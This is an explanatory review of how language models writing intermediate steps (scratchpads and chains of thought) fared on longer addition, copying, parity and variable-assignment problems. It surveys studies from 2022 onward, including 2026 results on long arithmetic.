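# Why language models that wrote out their steps failed on longer problems, 2022 to 2023

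## Written steps, problem length and the question at stake

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From late 2021, researchers trained or prompted such models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and scores on arithmetic, word problems and program tracing rose sharply. Studies from 2022 and the first half of 2023 then found that models that were almost perfect on problems of a familiar size often scored at chance, or zero, on longer problems of the same kind. Long addition works the same way on ten digits as on five, so a model that had learned the procedure should have handled both. The failures raised doubts about what the models had learned from the worked steps.

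### How a transformer produces text

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model computes one new token from the last vector in the top layer, appends it to the text, and runs all the layers again on the longer text. The number of layers is fixed. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the same 96 layers for a two-digit sum and a twenty-digit one.

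Inside each layer, attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each position i has a query vector qᵢ, and each position j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The score qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, measures how well the query matches the key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the result is close to a lookup of that position's value vector. A model that generates text can attend only to the current position and earlier ones, which include everything it has already written.

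A longer input increases the total amount of arithmetic, because the model compares each position with every earlier one, but it doesn't increase the number of consecutive stages before the next token appears. If a problem needs fifty operations, each using the result of the one before, a model that writes no steps has to fit all fifty into one pass through its layers, unless some parallel method gives the answer. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) took this limit to be at least part of the reason language models did badly at adding long numbers and predicting the output of programs.

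Writing steps gets round the limit. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) puts the intuition as a small sum: a model with L layers can carry out about L of the D consecutive steps that a task requires, but if the next token stores the point it has reached, the next run adds another L, and about D/L extra tokens are enough. (The tokens in that paper are dense vectors, which can hold more than a word can, so for ordinary text the figure is optimistic.)

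Without written steps, a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve at every input size. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. Many of the proofs that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which has a head that moves along a tape. The written tokens record each move and each symbol. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

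Theorems of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes this gap as substantial.

### Scratchpads and chains of thought

Nye and colleagues gave the name scratchpad to the intermediate computation steps that a model writes, usually in a fixed format, before its answer. In their scratchpad for 29 + 57, the model copies out the sum with a carry of 0, adds 9 and 7 to get a 6 and a carry of 1, adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and ends with 86. The carry is an example of state, the information that one step of a computation has to pass to the next. Without a scratchpad, the model must keep the carry in its vectors, but a scratchpad puts it in the text as a digit that the model can retrieve through attention. Nye and colleagues also hoped that writing the state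 down would stop small inaccuracies from building up, since a token can be a 0 or a 1 but not a value in between.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used ordinary language instead. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps written in sentences. In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the steps are that he started with 5, that two cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, chains of thought more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models they tested.

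They also checked whether the extra computation alone was responsible. They prompted the models to write a row of dots, one for each character of the equation the problem needed, and then the answer. The models did about as well with the dots as with no steps at all. So the content of the steps matters, which fits the idea that they store state, but the result doesn't show how the model gets from one step to the next.

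Researchers have two main ways of getting a model to write steps, and the later studies got quite different results from them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues. Few-shot prompting does not change the weights and instead puts a few worked examples, or exemplars, into the input before the question. Wei and colleagues used eight exemplars for most of their word problems.

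Nye and colleagues tested scratchpads on evaluating polynomials at a given point, using both prompting and fine-tuning. With four examples in the prompt, a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion weights from 8.8% to 20.1%. When they instead fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

### What counts as a longer problem

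Length generalization is the ability to learn from short instances of a problem and then solve longer ones. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. A problem is in-distribution if its length is within the range of the training data or the prompt, and out-of-distribution if it is longer. For a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning examples set that range. For a prompted model, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, count a problem as out-of-distribution when its answer is longer than any answer in the exemplars. This is a weaker sense of the term, since the model's original training text may well have included longer sums.

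Anil and colleagues wanted one notion of length that would cover tasks as different as running code and proving theorems. They describe a problem as an initial state followed by a variable number of transformations, each of which acts on the result of the one before. If s₀ is the initial state and x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the inputs that determine the transformations, then

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) for t = 1, 2, … n,

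and the answer is sₙ. A longer problem has a larger n and the same rule f.

The parity task is about the simplest case. It asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The state starts at 0, for even. A 1 in the input flips the state and a 0 leaves it alone. On the input 1 1 0 1 this gives:

| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after the bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

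The last state is 1, for odd, which is correct because the string has three ones. Anil and colleagues also used the bottom row as the scratchpad for this task. A model needs only the previous entry and the next input bit to write any entry in the row. A fifth bit would add one more entry, computed in the same way.

The size of the input in digits, bits or tokens can be a misleading measure of a problem's length. In the parity task, the state changes at each 1, so the strings 0000001 and 1111111 both have seven bits, but the first involves one state change and the second seven. Anil and colleagues therefore also counted state changes, which seemed to them the more relevant measure for transformers.

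Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in a problem. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines it with a computation graph, a diagram in which each node is a value and each arrow shows what that value came from. The depth is the longest path from an input to any node. The expressions (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) and ((2 + 3) + 4) + 1 both have three operations. The first has a depth of 2 because its two additions do not depend on each other, while the second has a depth of 3 because each operation after the first uses the previous result. Depth also need not grow with the size of the input. In the variable assignment task, where a model works out the final value of a variable in a short program of true/false assignments, a program may have twenty lines, only two of which affect the answer.

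Depth is a property of the procedure, though, and the same problem can be solved by procedures of different depths. Reading parity from left to right takes 16 dependent steps for 16 bits. Combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 4. A transformer without a scratchpad processes all positions at once within each layer, which gives some reason to expect it to learn the second kind of procedure, and that procedure may be very different from the one a person would write down.

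### Why length became the test

The reasoning behind the test is older than chains of thought. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, a 2017 paper on a network built for learning algorithms, reports that all five trained models got more than 90% of output bits right on inputs of length 4,001, and two got more than 99% right. These results were still not good enough, because a network that has truly inferred an algorithm should generalize to inputs of any length. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about language models. An algorithm does not depend on the particular input, so a model that executes one properly should not get worse outside its training range.

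Scores within the training range can't show whether a model has learned the procedure. A table of answers to every bit string of up to 20 bits would have about two million entries. It would give the correct parity for all of those strings but have no entry for a string of 21 bits. Nye and colleagues note in a footnote that transformers may be large enough to memorize, in effect, the solutions for all inputs up to a certain size. Real models presumably do something less crude, but any pattern specific to the sizes in training would also look exactly like the procedure until the problems got longer.

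Examples alone never single out one rule, so what a network does on longer inputs depends on biases that come from its architecture and training method. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. They trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 tasks and tested them on longer ones. Some models had enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly but never really generalized, however much data or training time they were given. These networks wrote no intermediate steps. Scratchpads looked promising because they spell out each application of the rule, which should remove much of the ambiguity.

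The test has limits, since *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) found that some models that were perfect on longer random inputs still failed on highly structured ones. Researchers still use the test, and it is still hard for transformers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that generalizing reliably to much greater lengths is difficult even with careful tuning.

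### Two readings of the written steps

Researchers have disagreed about what GPT-3 was doing when it added numbers. With exemplars but no written steps, the model got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues thought it was computing. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake more likely in calculating a sum than in recalling it from a table. Two years later, Anil and colleagues took GPT-3's trouble with longer numbers to imply that models fail to learn the general algorithm. They cited a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models calculate more accurately with terms that occur more often in the training data. Both observations can be true,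 because familiarity with the numbers could have helped even though few of the sums were in the training text.

One reading of written steps is that the model executes an algorithm, producing each line by applying the same rule, whatever the input size, to the state in the line before. Zhou and colleagues call this algorithmic reasoning. On this view, the model fails on longer problems because it makes errors in execution, such as fetching the wrong digit or stopping too early. Some evidence suggests that such errors occur in models that have otherwise learned a procedure. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used random sequences to test whether networks trained to count from one number to another relied on training statistics. The networks started in the right place and went up by one almost without error, even at lengths beyond their training, but those trained on shorter sequences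 did not reliably stop where they should.

The other reading is that the steps only imitate the form of a calculation, which the model picked up from the examples in its training data or the prompt. Dziri and colleagues give the fullest version of this reading. They argue that transformers match pieces of a new problem's computation graph to pieces that appeared in training and reproduce what followed, without learning the rules that connect them. This works when the pieces are familiar but fails when a larger problem combines them in new ways.

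*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a more recent example. A model trained on problems that apply a certain letter substitution twice received a problem that applied it only once, to the letters AABD. The correct answer was NNOQ. The model padded its chain to the length of a two-step solution and answered AABD, which is the result of applying the substitution twice. This problem was shorter than those in training, so neither a lack of room nor difficulty sustaining a long solution can explain the error.

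Both readings are plausible, and each explains some of the facts more easily. When Wei and colleagues examined 50 correct answers to word problems, the chains of thought were logically and mathematically sound in all but two, as one would expect if the steps helped produce the answers. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had chains that were almost correct, with a single slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The surface-pattern reading more easily explains why near-perfect scores on short problems can be such a poor predictor of performance on long ones. Both readings could also be partly right, since a model might apply the right rule at every step but find the next digit in a way that works only at the lengths it was trained on.

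Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought emulates the thought processes of a human reasoner, but that this does not establish whether the network is actually "reasoning", which they left as an open question.

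## Longer additions: losing track of the digits

To add two long numbers on paper, a person has to find the right two digits for each column and add them with any carry. The adding is the same in every column, but finding the right digits gets harder as the numbers get longer. Much of the evidence from addition suggests that language models had more trouble with finding the digits than with adding them.

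### The addition scratchpad, line by line

Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a separate token. Written out in full, their scratchpad for 29 + 57 has four lines, followed by the answer:

| Text | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | Copies the sum and sets the carry (C) to 0 |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | Adds 9 and 7, writes the 6 after the comma, sets the carry to 1 and copies only the digits it has not yet used |
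| , 8 6 C: 0 | Adds 2, 5 and the carry, and writes the 8 in front of the 6 |
| 0 8 6 | Puts the last carry in front of the result |
| 8 6 | Drops the zero and gives the answer |

Each line leaves out the digits that the model has already added, so the next pair to add is always the last digits of the two remaining numbers. This makes the pair easy to find but requires a lot of copying. Excluding the carries and the last two lines, the text for adding two n-digit numbers contains 3n(n + 1)/2 digits, only n of which are new results. For eight-digit numbers, 100 of the 108 digits are copies, and for ten-digit numbers, 155 of the 165 are. One copying error can make the answer wrong even if the model adds every column correctly.

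Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Training took 5,000 steps of 32 sums each, so a model saw a typical sum once or twice. They tested the models on 10,000 sums from the same range, 1,000 sums of nine-digit numbers and 1,000 of ten-digit numbers. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes to write the answer without writing out the steps.

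Within the training range, models above a certain size could do the sums with a scratchpad, while even the largest could not do them without one. On nine- and ten-digit sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely. The accuracy of models with a scratchpad rose steadily with size but stayed below 100% even for the largest.

Nye and colleagues presented this as better generalization, which is fair because the model they compared it with failed entirely. The upward trend also gave some reason to expect better results from models with over a billion weights. They achieved this by changing the task, whereas earlier researchers had designed new architectures.

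When a model trained with scratchpads was trained further to answer directly, the earlier training brought no significant benefit. The steps therefore seem to help because the model writes them out as it solves a problem, rather than because they make the training data richer. Scratchpads also raised accuracy on short synthetic Python programs from 20% to 41.5% after fine-tuning, but those test problems, like the polynomials, came from the same range as the training problems.

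In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) saw the addition result as a shortfall. A model with a billion weights had trained on 100,000 worked sums and still did not do well on sums that were one or two columns longer and needed no new rule. This is compatible with Nye and colleagues' description, because they compared the scratchpad with no scratchpad, while Qian and colleagues compared it with the perfect score that a model executing the procedure should get.

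### Copying and repeated digits

Qian and colleagues noticed that models using scratchpads did worse on addition when the numbers contained many repeated digits. They controlled the repetition with α, the probability that a digit repeats the one before it. At α = 0.1 the digits are random, and higher values give longer runs of one digit. Repetition doesn't make the arithmetic harder, so they suspected that the models had trouble with repeated symbols themselves. They tested this on copying, which involves no arithmetic.

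GPT-3 had four examples of copying in its prompt, while the 220-million-weight version of Google's T5 was fine-tuned on 2,000 random numbers of up to five digits. GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly. When the numbers repeated a single digit, it got everything right up to five digits but did not generalize well beyond about 30. T5 could copy random numbers of up to seven digits, but it copied only 78% of five-digit numbers correctly when they repeated a single digit, even though it had been trained on numbers of that length.

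Unfamiliar inputs probably contributed to the 78% result. Only about one in 10,000 random five-digit numbers consists of a single repeated digit, so T5 had probably never been trained on one. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because Qian and colleagues also trained a T5 model on data that included such numbers, up to 80 digits long, and it still made mistakes on the long ones.

One of T5's mistakes suggests how copying goes wrong. The input contained the digits 6 0 6 0 6 5, and the model wrote 6 0 6 5. This could happen if the model finds its place by searching the input for the last few digits it has written. The sequence 6 0 6 occurs twice in the input, followed the first time by 0 and the second time by 5. If the model picks the second occurrence, it writes 5 and skips two digits. A run such as 2 2 2 2 2 would be harder to copy this way because every place in it looks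 the same. The model would have to count or keep track of its previous position to find the next digit.

The attention keys of two identical digits differ only in what they encode about position and context, and in a long run of the same digit, the context is the same too. Qian and colleagues concluded that the usual way of encoding position may not be enough to pick out one digit among many identical ones. They inferred this from the models' mistakes and did not examine the attention weights.

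Reversing a list demands more of the same ability than copying does, because the distance back to the next item grows by two with every item instead of staying the same. GPT-3 could copy 80 random digits but did not generalize well beyond 20 items when reversing a list of words. On lists that were too long for them, models tended to write out only some of the items.

Newer models can still lose count, even when they reason first. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many items a model can count before errors set in. Past that point, 32 of 47 wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were exactly 100 too low, as 197 would be for 297. The model typically writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred somewhere in those steps.

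### Markers, finer steps, programs and a tutor

If a model can't tell one 2 from another, one remedy is to label them. Qian and colleagues added letters to the digits, either in order, so that 2 2 2 became A 2 B 2 C 2, or in random order. They also tried DeBERTa, a model that represents each token's content and position separately. With either method, models copied repeated digits with 100% accuracy within the training range. On longer numbers, the letters helped T5 a good deal, though it still did worse than GPT-3 without letters. DeBERTa failed on longer numbers, and on addition it scored nearly 100% within the training range and 0% beyond it.

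They then labelled every digit in the written steps with its source. For 11 + 25, the first column becomes

S[A] 1 + T[A] 5 + Z[A] 0 = R[A] 6, Z[B] 0

where S and T are the two numbers, Z is the carry, R is the result, and A and B are columns. A T5 model trained on one to five digits in this format scored 100% on those lengths and 0% on six to ten. Extending the training range to ten digits only moved the point of failure.

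This result is evidence against the idea that clear enough steps will teach the procedure. Every line stated where each digit came from, yet the model could write such lines perfectly only at familiar lengths, possibly because a model trained on five-digit numbers has had little or no practice with the labels for later columns. Qian and colleagues themselves doubted whether a model could handle markers it had not seen.

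Their next remedy was to break the work into smaller pieces. For each column, the prompt set out the two digits, the incoming carry, the sum, the new carry and the result so far. GPT-3 improved both within and beyond the range of its examples, by more than it did with coarser steps, and markers improved it again. T5 gained much less on longer sums, perhaps because fine-tuning it leads to overfitting more easily than prompting GPT-3 does. (Prompts that also explain the rule for the carry, which Zhou and colleagues tried later that year, got further.)

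With callable programs, GPT-3 no longer had to do the arithmetic itself. It wrote a call such as add(1, 5), an ordinary program worked out the result, and the text continued with "carry C: 0, result 6". This prevented mistakes in adding the digits, and GPT-3 did much better on long numbers. Its accuracy still fell as the numbers grew, because it had to choose which digits to put in the call and sometimes chose the wrong ones. These errors are probably the paper's best evidence that the model was losing track of the digits, since the main rival explanation, that it can't add, doesn't account for them.

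The last remedy removed the search for digits as well. Qian and colleagues compared it to a tutor who points at each digit in turn. A cursor starts at the right-hand end of the two numbers, and the model writes only actions. The action "lmov" moves the cursor one place to the left, "end" checks whether it has passed the last digit, and "add" calls a program that adds the two digits and the carry and writes down the result. For 11 + 25 the sequence is

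lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=T

With 15 examples of up to five digits, both GPT-3 and T5 scored 100% at every length tested, up to 30 digits for addition, 30 items for reversing and 80 digits for copying.

Qian and colleagues concluded from this that a demonstration has to include every action, because a model that has to work out a missing one from examples can make mistakes. That may be right, but the model has very little left to do in this set-up. It repeats three actions until it reaches the end, without writing any digits of the answer or looking for them in a long text. The perfect score supports their account of why models failed, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 could do long addition by itself.

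### The right rule and the wrong digit

Anil and colleagues defined problem length using the formula sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), in which the next input xₜ is already given. A model working from a long text has to find xₜ first, and the experiments with callable programs suggest that it can pick the wrong xₜ even when f is certain to be right. A wrong answer to a ten-digit sum is therefore weak evidence that a model can't add and carry.

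Moving one column to the left is part of the procedure for long addition. A model that finds its place by matching the last few digits is using a shortcut for that part, even if it does the rest properly. Such a model seems to have learned the rule for adding a column, but its way of finding the digits works only on short or varied numbers.

Later work gives good reason to think that trouble finding the right digits limits how long a sum models can add. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each, with running totals in a scratchpad. They gave digits in the same column the same position number, and used a second set of position numbers to match each number in the sum with its running total. Median accuracy stayed at 90% or more on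 sums of up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. Models with the same scratchpad but either of two other ways of handling position failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

The written steps were the same in all these models, so the difference came from the information about position. Cho and colleagues also started the position numbers at a random point in each training example. This gave the model practice with high position numbers that short sums would not otherwise reach. Labels that run in order from A do not provide this practice.

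Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gives evidence that a transformer can hold a method for adding long numbers, and that the obstacle is getting training to find it. An AI agent wrote new attention heads and neurons into the existing layers of two small Qwen models, without training them, and could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits. It did this ten times, and each time the modified model got every test sum right, up to 30 digits, without writing out steps. (A run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can still make the models fail, but random numbers seldom contain one.) After a light form of fine-tuning on 25,600 practice sums, the larger Qwen model got 91.5% of sums right at up to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and 0% at 21 to 30.

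Wei (2026) argues in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* that addition has no exceptions, so any accuracy below 100% proves that a network has learned something other than the rule. The paper's network trained on 16-digit sums and then added million-digit numbers without error. Each of its cells applies the same rule to itself and its neighbours, so the network never has to look up a digit elsewhere.

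The argument is reasonable if "the rule" means the whole procedure, but too strong if it means the rule for adding a single column. A program can add each column correctly and still get long sums wrong because a faulty pointer makes it read the wrong digits.

### Long arithmetic in 2026

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found misplaced digits in much stronger models. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to add two random numbers and write just the answer. They tested each model on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that could not run code fell well below 100% accuracy on longer numbers.

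An error counted as a misalignment if the answer's first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. It counted as a "close carry" error if the model carried from a column that adds up to 9 or failed to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, the two kinds made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, the kind of error a model would make if it lost track of the digits. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, so losing track of the digits isn't the only problem. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and a short token at the end seems to make misalignment more likely. But models with one token per digit tended to make more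 misalignments overall, so the grouping can't be the root cause.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that Google's Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for additions of different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify a method. The model's accuracy changed erratically with length. It followed the curve that the paper predicts only when the prompt made the model split each number into a list of digits and write out every intermediate result.

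The newest models can solve much longer problems. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models without tools on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers, with 20 problems at each length. Most models had 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer. The table gives some of the models' scores out of 20 on the harder problems.

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
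|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The nine- and ten-digit sums from 2021 no longer challenge leading models. The top four in the table also got every multiplication right, whereas a fine-tuned GPT-3 had failed at multiplication outside its training range. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each wrong answer was complete and well within the token limit, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit could be an isolated slip, but hundreds look more like the result of dropping or repeating a digit, which would shift everything on one side of it.

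Many of the other failures happened because the model ran out of tokens. This caused eight of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 errors on 1,000-digit sums and most of the errors by the three open models in the table. The scratchpad of Nye and colleagues would need about 1.5 million digits for a sum of that length. Models that finish within the limit must be using much shorter formats, with less copying and presumably more looking back at digits much earlier in the text.

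Written steps still make a large difference. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested slightly older models on four-digit multiplication without written steps. Gemini 3 Flash got 96.0% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7%, although the second figure may suffer from selection effects because researchers can't write the start of that model's reply for it. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the numbers from 1 to 100 before its answer, its score rose to 72.8%. Some newer models may therefore be able to use extra tokens that hold no intermediate results, whereas in 2022 Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from rows of dots on word problems.

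Comparisons over time need some care because a test's answer key can be wrong. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of multiplication, found no model in May 2025 that could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. But the programming language JavaScript had rounded the product in its answer key, so the test could have counted a correct answer as a mistake. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all of the test's problems right, including that one.

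Mohsenvand also built a system that reverses the roles in the tutor of Qian and colleagues, so that the model does the arithmetic and a program makes the moves. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, solved 23 of the 220 problems when it answered directly and 3 when it reasoned first. Mohsenvand trained it on single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. At each step, the model receives three cells of a worksheet, which for addition are two digits and a carry, and writes the result. An ordinary program moves from column to column. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur. The trained model got all of them right, and the system then solved all 220 problems. Both systems were exact at every length tested, and neither required the model to find a digit in a long text.

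## Parity and variable assignment: shortcuts that survive training on steps

Parity needs even less arithmetic than addition. The state and the next bit are each 0 or 1, so the rule for one step covers only four cases. If a model gets long strings wrong, the difficulty of the calculation is very unlikely to be the reason. Anil and colleagues used parity and variable assignment to find out what models learn when fine-tuned on short problems, first with answers alone and then with a scratchpad.

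### Answers without steps

The models came from LaMDA, a family of Google language models, and had between 244 million and 64 billion weights. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned them on random strings of 10 to 21 bits (an appendix to the paper gives 3 to 20) and tested them on strings of 3 to 40. Accuracy was close to perfect within the training range and fell quickly on longer strings. The largest model had much the same difficulty as the smallest.

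The programs for variable assignment had two or three variables. Each line negated a variable or combined two of them with "and", "or" or "exclusive or", so nearly every line affected the answer. The models trained on programs of 3 to 8 lines and were tested on programs of up to 19. Again they did almost perfectly on the lengths they had trained on and badly on longer programs, regardless of model size.

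To measure how badly models failed on longer programs, Anil and colleagues trained a model with 422 million weights on programs whose lines they had shuffled, while keeping the original answers. This model could not have learned to execute the programs, because its training data lacked the original order of the operations. It could only learn statistical hints, such as a tendency for programs with many "and" operations to end in False. On programs longer than those in training, the models trained on intact programs did about as well as this one, so whatever they had learned about the order of the lines did not measurably help.

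Performance on long strings also depended on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Two models with the same architecture, the same data and roughly the same loss on short strings could differ widely on long ones if their settings differed. Larger learning rates gave the best results on long strings. Evidently, models could learn to solve the short problems in several ways, which did not all work equally well on long ones.

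### Thirty bits, and only the number of ones changes

A string longer than those in training has more tokens, its last bits sit in positions the model has never used, and it usually has more ones. Anil and colleagues separated the effect of more ones from the other two by giving every string exactly 30 bits and changing only the number of ones. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30.

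Accuracy was 100% within the range. Outside it, accuracy was no better than chance on average, but swung between 0% and nearly 100% from one count to the next. When a string had far more ones than zeros, or far more zeros than ones, the models tended to give the same answer every time. For instance, a model that answers "odd" for every string with more than 20 ones is right for strings with 21 or 23 ones and wrong for strings with 22 or 24.

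A model that read the string from left to right and flipped its state at each 1 should not behave like this, because the individual steps are the same in a string with 25 ones as in a string with 15. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models counted all the ones together and then used learned thresholds to turn the count into an answer. Such a model has to learn the answer for each count separately, so learning that 18 is even and 19 is odd doesn't help it with 21.

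The experiments on more varied programs, with four to ten variables, also pointed to parallel processing, but the results were more favourable. Anil and colleagues trained a model with 255 million weights on programs with up to 15 operations, then tested it on programs with 20. At any given reasoning depth, its accuracy was about the same as on the shorter programs. Extra lines did little harm as long as the longest chain of dependent steps stayed within the range seen in training. A model would be expected to behave this way if it worked out all the variables it could at once, then the variables that depend on those, and so on. This is a genuine procedure, although it doesn't go line by line, and a network with a fixed number of layers can repeat it only a limited number of times in one pass.

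### The same failure with a scratchpad

A scratchpad should have made counting unnecessary. The model learned to write the running parity before the answer, one entry for each bit, with a full pass through its layers for every entry. For variable assignment, the model copied the program and added a comment after each line giving the variable's new value.

Models fine-tuned on these scratchpads were nearly perfect on familiar lengths but failed on longer problems in much the same way as models fine-tuned on answers alone. Larger models did no better. Showing a large model a few worked scratchpads in its prompt, without fine-tuning, worked considerably better. The fine-tuning failure is the most important result in this half of the paper because it can't be explained by having too few layers for a long calculation, as the earlier failures could. The training data also spelled out every state,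 so the examples made the intended procedure clear.

Anil and colleagues first suspected the position of the input bits. If each bit is one token, the bit that the model needs for its next entry is always as many tokens back as the string is long. A model trained on strings of up to 21 bits has therefore never had to look back more than 21 tokens for that bit, but a 40-bit string requires it to look back 40. LaMDA tracks position with learned adjustments to the attention scores that depend on the distance between two tokens, and short strings may leave the adjustments for longer distances untrained. Anil and colleagues also suspected the marker that ends the output, since earlier research had found that models trained to produce one tend to stop too soon on longer problems.

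They tested both ideas by padding the strings with dummy tokens, shown here as dashes:

| Text | Padded example |
|---|---|
| Input | - - 1 0 1 1 0 1 - - - - |
| Scratchpad | - - 1 1 0 1 1 0 - - - - |

Using the same padding in the input and the scratchpad, and the same total length for every problem, keeps the bit the model needs at a constant distance and makes every output end after the same number of tokens. This helped, but the models still had serious trouble with longer strings, so unfamiliar distances and early stopping were only part of the problem.

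When the input was too long, the models made mistakes even in early entries, at step numbers they had practised many times. The first few entries for a 40-bit string were less accurate than the first few for a 20-bit string, which a build-up of small errors alone would not explain. Something about the rest of the input was interfering with steps that didn't depend on it.

Anil and colleagues blamed distractors, the tokens that the correct procedure does not need for the current step. They trained four models with padding. One could attend to everything, one had its scratchpad limited to the latest entry, one had its input limited to the relevant part, and one had both restrictions. The last generalized perfectly to longer strings. The input was the greater source of distraction, since hiding its unneeded bits helped more than hiding old scratchpad entries.

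A model that sees only the current state and the next bit has just four cases to learn, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The restrictions also applied during training, so the result can't prove that an ordinary scratchpad model had learned those cases. But it does show that finding the right tokens was the hard part. The same was true in the addition experiments of Qian and colleagues, where GPT-3 got every sum right once a cursor located the digits for it.

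*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) describes a network with about 200 weights that could delete tokens as well as write them, which let it remove distractors. It deleted any 0s among the first two bits, deleted both bits if they were 1s, and repeated this until at most a single 1 remained. After training on strings of two bits, it computed parity correctly for strings of every length. An ordinary model that could only add tokens failed beyond its training lengths, despite having far more weights and training examples.

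### Why counting comes naturally to a transformer

Liu, Ash and colleagues developed a theory of these parallel solutions in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). It concerns machines with a finite number of states, in which each state depends on the previous state and the current input symbol. This is the formula that Anil and colleagues used for problem length, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). The machine that computes parity is one of the simplest, with two states.

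A transformer could imitate such a machine on T symbols by using T layers, one for each step. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that produces the same states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly right for every string of length T.

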